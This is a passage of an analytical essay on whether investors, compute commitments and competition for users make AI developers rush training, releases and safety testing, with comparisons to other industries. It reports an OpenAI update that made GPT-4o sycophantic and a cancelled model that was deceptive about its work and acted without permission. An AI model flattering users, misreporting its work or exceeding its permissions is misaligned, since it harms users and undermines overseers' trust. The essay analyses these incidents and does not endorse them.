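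## Do investors and the need for revenue force speed?

AI developers need more money than their customers have so far paid them, and they raise the rest from investors who expect them to stay among the leading developers. Anthropic has agreed to pay $900.9 billion over the next two decades, mostly for computing, and its revenue must keep growing fast to cover the bills, so a long delay would be expensive. But there is little evidence that investors order AI companies to hurry, and companies that could easily afford to wait have raced too.

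### From computing contracts to the next model

A developer has to reserve data centres and chips years before it knows how much revenue they will bring in. Amodei described the problem at a conference in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If Anthropic reserves too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may be unable to pay.

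Anthropic disclosed the size of the bet in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. The figures below come from that filing and a November amendment, as reported in Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) and by EconoTimes. The third-quarter revenue and the last two rows are calculated by subtraction.

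| Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.28 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure for developing future models, first half of 2026 | $9.7 billion |
| Obligations due October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| Obligations from then until the end of 2030 | $380.9 billion, about $117 billion a year |
| Obligations after 2030 | about $449 billion |

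Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little customers use its models, but those customers have committed to little future spending. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It can pay its bills only if customers keep choosing its models.

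Investors cover the gap between what a developer spends and what it earns. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and later at $965 billion, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the company sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if revenue grows for years. A high valuation lets a company raise more money for a smaller stake. It can then sign more computing contracts and train a better model, which supports the next valuation.

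Mills argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic must keep offering better models to justify their valuations. This is plausible, but investors may be paying for more than the latest model. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at 6 to 12 months, and argues that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. Many businesses have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into how they produce software, and replacing it would be harder than swapping one model for another. If this is right, a delay of a few weeks should hardly affect Anthropic's value.

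OpenAI is still private and publishes no comparable accounts. In November 2025 Altman said its computing commitments were about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and that he expected annualised revenue to end the year above $20 billion. He acknowledged that this required revenue to keep growing. The commitments were about 70 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, compared with about 13 times for Anthropic now. The OpenAI figures are a year old and came from a social media post, but they suggest that it was relying even more heavily on growth than Anthropic is now.

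Financial pressure could make AI developers move faster because investors demand speed, because managers believe investors want it, or because managers have to hurry to cover the company's costs. Each explanation needs separate evidence, since a company could be free of one pressure and still face the others.

### Do investors give the orders?

Investors have imposed conditions on AI companies. When SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, it reserved the right to cut its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change that October. Investors also pressed for Altman's return after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, and he was back within days. Neither public dispute was about a release date. Mills reports the views of industry insiders and critics, but gives no example of an investor asking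 a developer to skip a test or launch sooner.

Anthropic's public shareholders could not give such an order. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

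Shareholders who cannot vote out the management can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money. For a company this valuable, though, the penalty is small. Raising $50 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion means giving up about 3.3% of the company. If the valuation fell by a third, it would mean giving up 5%. Investors would have real power only if they became unwilling to provide the money at almost any price. (A falling share price also affects employees who own shares.)

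Investors' orders and the need for their money don't seem to be the main cause of speed, because Google and Meta are largely free of both and have still moved fast. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, which made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and can pay for a great deal of AI development itself. Yet Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and its successor three months later. Mark Zuckerberg likewise controls Meta, which has also raced and pays for AI out of a profitable advertising business. These companies may still care about their share prices, but nobody outside could have forced them to keep up this pace.

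### Do managers hurry to please them?

Managers often act on what they think shareholders want without being told. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives in the United States. Eighty percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project to meet the target, even if the delay somewhat reduced the company's value.

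Pressure to raise short-term profit could slow AI development, because the quickest way to improve one quarter's profit would be to train less. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and about four times as much on computing and infrastructure for future models. Investors push a developer towards speed only while they care more about growth than current profit, as they evidently do when they value a company at 22 times its revenue.

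Executives at AI companies have said little about how investors influence particular decisions. In his September essay Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and in November he called the race to the bottom "very real". Both remarks are about the industry rather than any decision at Anthropic.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The decision is evidence against the idea that developers will take any money they can get. It also suggests that OpenAI's managers thought it would be hard to combine safety work with a public offering, perhaps because they expected new shareholders to dislike delays. But OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as doubts about the price it would get for its shares. It could also keep raising money privately,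 and it could postpone the share sale without delaying a model.

Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Eleven days after the shares began trading, Anthropic announced its training hold of at least six weeks. The timing doesn't reveal much, because a company would sell shares first whether it feared investors' reaction to a delay or needed their money to afford one.

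*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list such dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the warning also makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they never expected caution. Some analysts had already identified caution as a commercial risk. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. Managers who read such advice have reason to expect that some investors will count a delay against them, even if nobody asks for speed.

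### Do the bills leave a choice?

There is much better evidence that spending commitments create pressure. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. Companies tend to emphasise dangers in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over any they leave out, but the figures support this warning. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would bring in about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due, leaving nothing for staff or other costs. Its obligations then rise to an average of $117 billion a year.

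This makes growth necessary, but it doesn't rule out a pause. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the amount raised in November at $81.3 billion, more than the year's obligations, although part of it may have gone to existing shareholders selling at the same time. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said the company plans its computing around a scenario near the 10th percentile of possible growth. That leaves Anthropic some room, because revenue should exceed the plan about nine times out of ten if its forecasts are sound.

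To estimate what a pause in new releases might cost, suppose Anthropic's annual revenue rate starts at $68 billion and would otherwise double smoothly over the next year, but the pause stops all growth while it lasts.

| Length of the release hold | Revenue over the year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $98 billion | |
| Six weeks | $91 billion | $7 billion |
| Four months | $80 billion | $18 billion |

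Even after a four-month hold, revenue would exceed the $70.7 billion due, though probably not Anthropic's total costs. The real loss could be smaller, because new customers would keep adopting the existing models, or much larger if a rival released something better and customers left. A training hold wouldn't reduce sales until the delayed model would otherwise have gone on sale.

Anthropic owes about $8 billion every six weeks whether or not it trains a new model, so a training hold doesn't cause that expense. During a hold, it can use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. But the chip contracts still encourage speed. Once a company has paid for the chips, another training run costs little extra, so waiting saves little. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, its other models used most of the freed computing power.

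The commitments also result from earlier decisions. A developer that intended to spend several months of every lead on testing could have signed smaller contracts, or paid more for the right to cancel them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed huge ones because they expected demand for AI to grow quickly and wanted to be able to meet it. The bills therefore can't explain why these companies chose to expand so fast. But they make it harder to slow down later, because a company that becomes more worried about safety in 2027 will still have to pay for the growth it planned in 2026.

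### How the stock market reacted to talk of slowing down

Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7% higher on November 30, after the company announced its training delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed 15.86% higher, at $106.45. In this case, investors did not appear to punish caution.

But the delay wasn't the only news. Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, after a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes most of the rise to this. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that Cloudflare rose 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks 10.1%. Both are cybersecurity companies, which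 a delay in training one AI model wouldn't obviously help. 정 also mentions investors looking for a bargain, since Anthropic's shares had fallen below their original price the week before. The whole market rose too, and Alphabet gained 7.4%.

The timing of the gains is another reason for doubt. Anthropic's shares had already climbed about 11% on the Friday before the announcement (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). About half of Monday's rise came after the market opened, when the delay was already public.

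Economists usually isolate the effect of an announcement by working out how a share normally moves with the market and subtracting that from the day's change. This takes months of trading data, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days. They were also very volatile. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97, about 13% lower. The November rise therefore shows at most that a delay of about six weeks did not cause a collapse, and investors might react differently to a delay of six months.

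The market had reacted less favourably in September to the chief executives' calls for an industry-wide slowdown. On the Monday after those calls, Nvidia lost $176.6 billion in value, according to 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% (凤凰网科技, *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌*, 2026). But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) suggests that investors were separating companies that sell AI equipment from those that could profit by buying less of it.

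That day's prices are no easier to interpret than November's, because an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a widely reported warning about human extinction. Roytburg's distinction still matters, because if all developers slow down together, each can spend less without falling behind the others, and its shareholders may welcome that. Investors have seen very few examples of a developer slowing down alone.

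### Financial pressure and safety in other industries

Researchers have studied whether financial pressure makes companies less safe, though not in AI. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. But bad management might have caused both the low profits and the poor safety.

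Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) dealt with this problem more directly in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* by studying changes in American companies' cash flow that the companies' own management hadn't caused. Injury rates rose when companies had less cash and fell when they had more, which is good evidence that a shortage of money can make a workplace less safe.

Pressure to satisfy investors can have a similar effect at companies that are not short of money. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) combined injury records from individual American workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or barely beat the forecast than when it missed or beat it comfortably, or roughly one worker in 24 hurt per year rather than one in 27. Companies that met or barely beat the forecast also had heavier workloads and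 made unusually deep cuts in spending that was easy to postpone. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, but bad management alone can't easily explain the pattern, since companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries.

As in these businesses, a manager at an AI company who needs a better quarter can shorten a safety test without investors noticing. Cash shortages probably matter less to Anthropic at present because it has just raised a record sum, but they could become important if growth slowed while computing bills kept rising. Google and Meta are better protected, and a smaller developer without a profitable parent company would be more exposed.

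The incentive to cut corners may be stronger in AI than in a factory. Caskey and Ozel found a larger effect where employers' premiums for workers' injury insurance depended less on their own injury claims. AI companies are a more extreme case, because no premium could make a developer pay in advance for all the harm it might cause. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A developer's shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested.

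Going public may also affect speed, though not necessarily by increasing it. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American companies that went public with others that filed to do so but withdrew. To separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies, he used stock market swings that occurred while they were deciding. After companies went public, their own inventions became less important, as measured by patents, and they lost skilled inventors, although they also hired new ones and bought inventions from elsewhere. AI companies need so much capital that the money from a listing could outweigh this effect.

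Anthropic hasn't been public long enough to show which effect is stronger. It now faces analysts' forecasts every quarter. If Caskey and Ozel's finding applies to AI, the company will be most tempted to shorten its tests when revenue is just short of a forecast and a new model could make up the difference.

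## Does competition for users set release dates?

Competition for users has moved some release dates, and at OpenAI it has shortened safety tests at least once. But in most of the documented cases, the company that rushed was trying to catch up with a rival's model and had little or no lead. The main exception is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024.

### Google's "code red"

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency in which staff put other work aside. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten Google's search engine, according to Fortune (2025). Google had been reluctant to release chatbots until then, but in February 2023 it announced one called Bard. An advertisement showed Bard making an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value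 in a day.

In April of that year, Bloomberg reported that one Google employee who tried Bard before its release had called it a pathological liar, and that the head of the company's AI governance team had overruled colleagues who judged it unready. Google replied that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards. If Bloomberg's account is right, fear of losing users did weaken a safety review, but at a company that was trying to catch up.

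### GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo ranked first on Chatbot Arena, narrowly ahead of models from Anthropic and Google. Google's annual developer conference was set for May 14, and OpenAI expected Google to preview a model with abilities similar to the unreleased GPT-4o's. OpenAI scheduled the GPT-4o launch for May 13.

*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) drew on anonymous interviews with current and former staff. One source said safety teams had nine days to assess GPT-4o and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. They pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not change. Testing was not entirely complete at launch, although a preliminary assessment had found the model safe to release.

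According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal, the testing period was a single week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week was enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had afterwards agreed not to work that way again. His concessions are better evidence than the anonymous complaints because he was defending the launch.

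He also described some precautions. The team rehearsed the tests for weeks beforehand so that it could start as soon as it had the model. In April, it also agreed with Murati that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would keep the launch date but release an earlier version that it had already tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* shows that testing began well before the final week. More than 100 outside red-teamers tested successive versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, until late June, six weeks after it. Some of the later work may have concerned features OpenAI hadn't yet released, since the company held back part of the model's audio and video abilities.

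After the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated a "medium" risk for persuasion, might be persuasive enough to count as "high" under the company's rules. A "high" rating would have barred its release. OpenAI attributed the higher result to a flaw in the later tests and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over persuasion, but readiness alone doesn't easily explain why OpenAI launched the model one day before a competitor's conference, after staff had asked for more time.

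OpenAI rushed the launch and gave up testing time to get headlines that would otherwise have gone to Google. If it had launched two weeks later, it would have had the same model and roughly the same lead.

Kahn and colleagues report a similar dispute over o1. OpenAI was clearly ahead when it released o1 in September 2024, because no rival had a comparable reasoning model. Some staff thought o1 performed too inconsistently and was not safe enough, and the team that refines models was still working on it after the launch. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely. Their source said Altman wanted a quick release largely to impress investors in a funding round. The o1 release is therefore better evidence of financial pressure than of competition for users.

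### From months of testing to days

OpenAI promised more testing time after GPT-4o. But in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate its next major model, o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper had spoken to eight staff members and outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless".

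The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two shortcuts. OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models to measure how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, but had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models. It also tested "checkpoints", versions saved before training was complete. This lets testing and training overlap but may miss problems that appear later. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automated tests had sped up the work and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

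METR tested o3 for OpenAI, and its account supports part of the Financial Times story. METR wrote that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). An evaluation that underestimates what a model can do may also underestimate its dangers.

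The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the effect of competition. GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance, while OpenAI had already built and tested several reasoning models before o3. It had also announced an early version of o3 in December 2024, so testers may have known the general approach for months. Even so, automation can't explain why METR had too little time.

The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped several public rankings since late March, so OpenAI was at best level with its main competitor until it released o3 on April 16. No rival had offered a comparable model when GPT-4 underwent six months of testing. Testing time shrank as OpenAI's lead did, as *Racing to the Precipice* predicts.

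### An update that users liked

OpenAI made a different mistake in the same month. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them even when this could harm them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it.

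The problem was obvious by April 27, and the company began restoring the old version the next day. It later promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users reacted positively.

Haste explains little of OpenAI's decision to release the update. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and hadn't planned to announce it, so it could have waited two weeks without losing any publicity. No competitor's launch is known to have forced the date. Competition for users still mattered, because OpenAI let users' approval outweigh its own testers' doubts.

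User preferences had shaped GPT-4o from the start. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that OpenAI trained the model on a huge number of comparisons in which ChatGPT users chose the better of two answers. Early versions trained this way were hardly better at science or reasoning in the company's own tests, but people liked them.

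### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and took first place from OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. On December 1, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red." Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that his memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising and AI agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

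TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release forward to December 9 from later in the month. Some employees had reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, denied that the code red was why the model came out that week. She said that it helped with the release but that the model had "been in the works for a while" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the memo.

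Both accounts could be true, because a company can spend months building a model and still bring its launch forward by a week or two. If The Verge was right, competition with Google moved the date by less than three weeks, since GPT-5.2 was due in December anyway. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures, and there is no public evidence that it shortened the safety tests for GPT-5.2.

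OpenAI was behind in capability but still far ahead in users. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, compared with 650 million a month for Google's Gemini app. They also quote Altman as saying, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." The company had declared code reds before, in response to DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), its chief research officer, Mark Chen, described them as a way to focus staff on one goal. That makes any single code red weaker evidence of panic, but also suggests that OpenAI routinely reorganises its work in response to competitors.

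### Releases in 2026

Competition had less influence on release dates in 2026. Google was behind Anthropic in coding when it held its May conference, but The Information noted that Google did not release a new "pro" version of Gemini there. Google may not have had one ready, but a rival's lead and a large audience were not enough to make it launch one.

In June, Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the US government had asked for a staggered release. The Information reported that he considered this the best way to make the model widely available as soon as possible. OpenAI still wanted to release quickly, but the government now had more influence over the date than competition from Google did.

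The best counterexample came on September 28, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more capable than its predecessor but more deceptive about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

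Cancelling it may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. The company had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so its customers already had a new model. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day, when a show of caution would have been useful. And customers would have noticed the faults, and few businesses want an assistant that lies about its work.

### Was the hurried company ahead?

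The cases look different depending on whether "ahead" refers to capability or to users.

| Release | Company | Position in capability before release | Position in chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Google | Behind | Behind |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI | Narrowly ahead | Ahead |
| o1, September 2024 | OpenAI | Ahead | Ahead |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI | Level or behind | Ahead |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | OpenAI | Behind | Ahead |

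OpenAI had the most users at all four of its launches, but it hurried GPT-5.2, and probably o3, after losing its lead in capability. A developer in that position isn't spending a lead on speed, because waiting would put it further behind. OpenAI was ahead in capability only when it launched GPT-4o and o1, and the o1 launch seems to have had more to do with investors than with competition for users.

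The record is also skewed toward OpenAI, which accounts for four of the five cases. Its former employees have talked to reporters more than most, so similar haste at Anthropic, Google or xAI could have gone unreported.

### Do users reward the company that is first?

A company that releases first can keep users through habit. People who already use one chatbot every day have little reason to try another, and they may lose what it has stored from their earlier conversations if they switch. Businesses that change models have to test their software again. Askell and colleagues add that an early company can secure scarce talent, data and hardware. But a later one can learn from the first company's research and from how customers responded to its product.

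Some users seem to switch easily. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, wrote that he had used ChatGPT daily for three years but would not go back after two hours with Gemini 3 (eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*). Overall traffic to ChatGPT's website changed little. Kahn and colleagues report that visits fell to 5.84 billion in November 2025 after reaching 6 billion in October, but November is a day shorter. If October's total was almost exactly 6 billion, daily visits rose slightly, from about 194 million to about 195 million.

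Gemini's growth doesn't closely follow its capability either. Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* that Google's app gained 200 million monthly users in about three months. Nearly all of that growth came before Gemini 3, while OpenAI's GPT-5 held first place on Epoch AI's index. Google had released a popular image generator in August and could promote Gemini through nine products with more than a billion users each. Many people presumably used both Gemini and ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore lost ground in the competition for users while it had the best model, and a faster release might not have prevented this.

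Users may not even want the newest model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, Platformer described a huge backlash from people who wanted the old model back. Attachment to a particular model makes users harder for a rival to win over and gives a leader more time before it has to release the next one.

Businesses have moved more of their spending. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market had fallen to 27% by late 2025, from 50% in 2023, while Anthropic's had risen to 40%. OpenAI disputes the figures, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Yet in a survey Menlo published in July 2025, only 11% of respondents had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. When a market is growing fast, shares can shift quickly without much switching because new customers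 choose different suppliers from earlier ones.

If this is how the market works, a developer that delays a release by a month mostly loses some of that month's new customers. It would keep most of its existing ones unless a rival's model were much better. That loss matters, but it is far smaller than the sudden mass departure of customers that a code red seems meant to prevent.

Customers could also reward caution. Askell and colleagues explain that a market encourages safe products when buyers can tell which ones are safe, but that buyers of AI systems usually can't. Customers will notice if an agent deletes files without permission, but people who use a chatbot to write emails won't notice how long the developer spent checking whether the model could help build a biological weapon.

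### Release dates and training

Competition for users affects releases more visibly than it affects training. OpenAI already had a tested version of GPT-5.2 before the code red, so the code red can't have sped up that model's main training. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) notes that OpenAI was developing several releases at once. A company with several models in preparation can respond to a rival by launching whichever is closest to ready.

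The code red was also supposed to speed up later models. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said it was about "starting to push on the rate at which we see improvement" in particular areas (Fortune (2025)). The code red was due to last eight weeks and end with another release in late January. Eight weeks is enough time for more post-training, but probably not for designing and training a much larger model.

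Competing for users can take effort away from more advanced AI, because a developer may build a more likeable model rather than a more capable one. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, the Wall Street Journal's account suggested that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of AGI to concentrate on ChatGPT. The memo also asked for better use of "user signals", the kind of data that had contributed to the sycophancy problem.

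The two pressures are harder to separate over a longer period. A company can bring one launch forward without training anything new, but to keep matching rivals that release a better model every few months, it must always have a successor in training. Competition for users therefore gives a leader some reason to keep training, though it explains launching two weeks early much better than starting a training run six months early.

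### Rushed science and lenient garages

Research on other fields can measure the harm done by haste more precisely. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. They deposit their structures in a public database that scores each one on objective measures, such as how much fine detail the data can resolve. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite each of about 20,000 structures.

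They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The more important ones were 4 percentage points, or about 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, on projects that typically take 1.8 years, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, that difference would move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

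Controlling for the size and complexity of the structures reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth, which suggests that the difficulty of studying important proteins explains little of it. The link between importance and low quality was also weaker among publicly funded groups whose mission was to map many proteins rather than to publish first. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to be. Scientists who thought theirs was very competitive said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks.

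Later teams eventually repaired most of the damage, but improving a structure usually requires a whole new experiment, so the repairs cost an estimated $2.3 to $6.6 billion. Yet Hill and Stein's earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although winners received more attention. People evidently rush even when finishing second is still worth a good deal.

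This is strong evidence that competition lowers quality, but it doesn't show what a leader does, because the biologists couldn't see one another's progress and didn't know who was ahead. AI developers know more about their rivals' progress, at least on released models.

Customers can also push a business towards carelessness directly. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities. Drivers whose cars fail have to pay for repairs, so many prefer a lenient tester, even though the pollution harms everyone. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a milder version of the same problem, because users liked being told what they wanted to hear.

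Together, the two studies make it more plausible that competition weakens checks when customers can't see the results or don't want them. But neither study measures release dates, and emissions testers don't race to develop new technology.

### Boeing and Samsung

Boeing is a well-documented case of a company that hurried to keep customers. In December 2010 its rival Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that used about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane. But in July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 planes from Airbus, and the next month Boeing committed instead to the 737 MAX, a version of its existing 737 with new engines.

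The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down, and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. In 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee concluded that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a reason to play down the new software. Boeing acknowledged making mistakes. For the first crash, Indonesia's investigators also blamed maintenance errors and the crew's handling of the flight, so competition wasn't the only cause.

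Like OpenAI in December 2025, Boeing was responding to a rival that had moved first. The 737 MAX took almost six years to enter service, so it was not rushed in the ordinary sense. Competition did harm mainly by leading Boeing to rule out changes that would have delayed the plane or driven away customers.

Official findings do not clearly show that Samsung rushed the Galaxy Note 7, though it is often cited as a rushed product. Samsung, which sold more smartphones than any other company, released the phone on August 19, 2016, four weeks before Apple's iPhone 7. Batteries began catching fire, and Samsung recalled 2.5 million phones within two weeks. Some of the replacements also caught fire, and Samsung stopped selling the phone in October.

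Samsung and three outside firms published their findings in January 2017, after tests on 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. They found different faults in the batteries from two suppliers. In the original phones, the battery casing was too small and bent an electrode, while some replacement batteries had welding defects and missing insulation. They did not attribute the faults to the launch date. Bloomberg had reported that managers brought the launch forward because they expected an unexciting iPhone, but Samsung said it releases products only when they are ready. Haste is a more plausible explanation for the faults in the replacements, which Samsung began handing out less than three weeks after the recall.

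Samsung estimated that its burning phones would cost it more than $5 billion in profit, and Boeing lost far more from its grounded aircraft. Both companies had strong financial reasons to avoid these failures, because the manufacturer bears most of the cost. The harm from an AI catastrophe would be shared with others, so a developer has less to lose by shortening its tests.

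## Do staff rewards and departures favour speed?

Staff at AI companies have good reasons to want fast growth, since they own shares and launches help their careers. Some of their most worried colleagues have also left. There is far less evidence that any of this has affected when a company trained or released a model. Staff acting together have made a large AI company reverse a decision at least twice, and one of those reversals favoured restraint.

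### Shares

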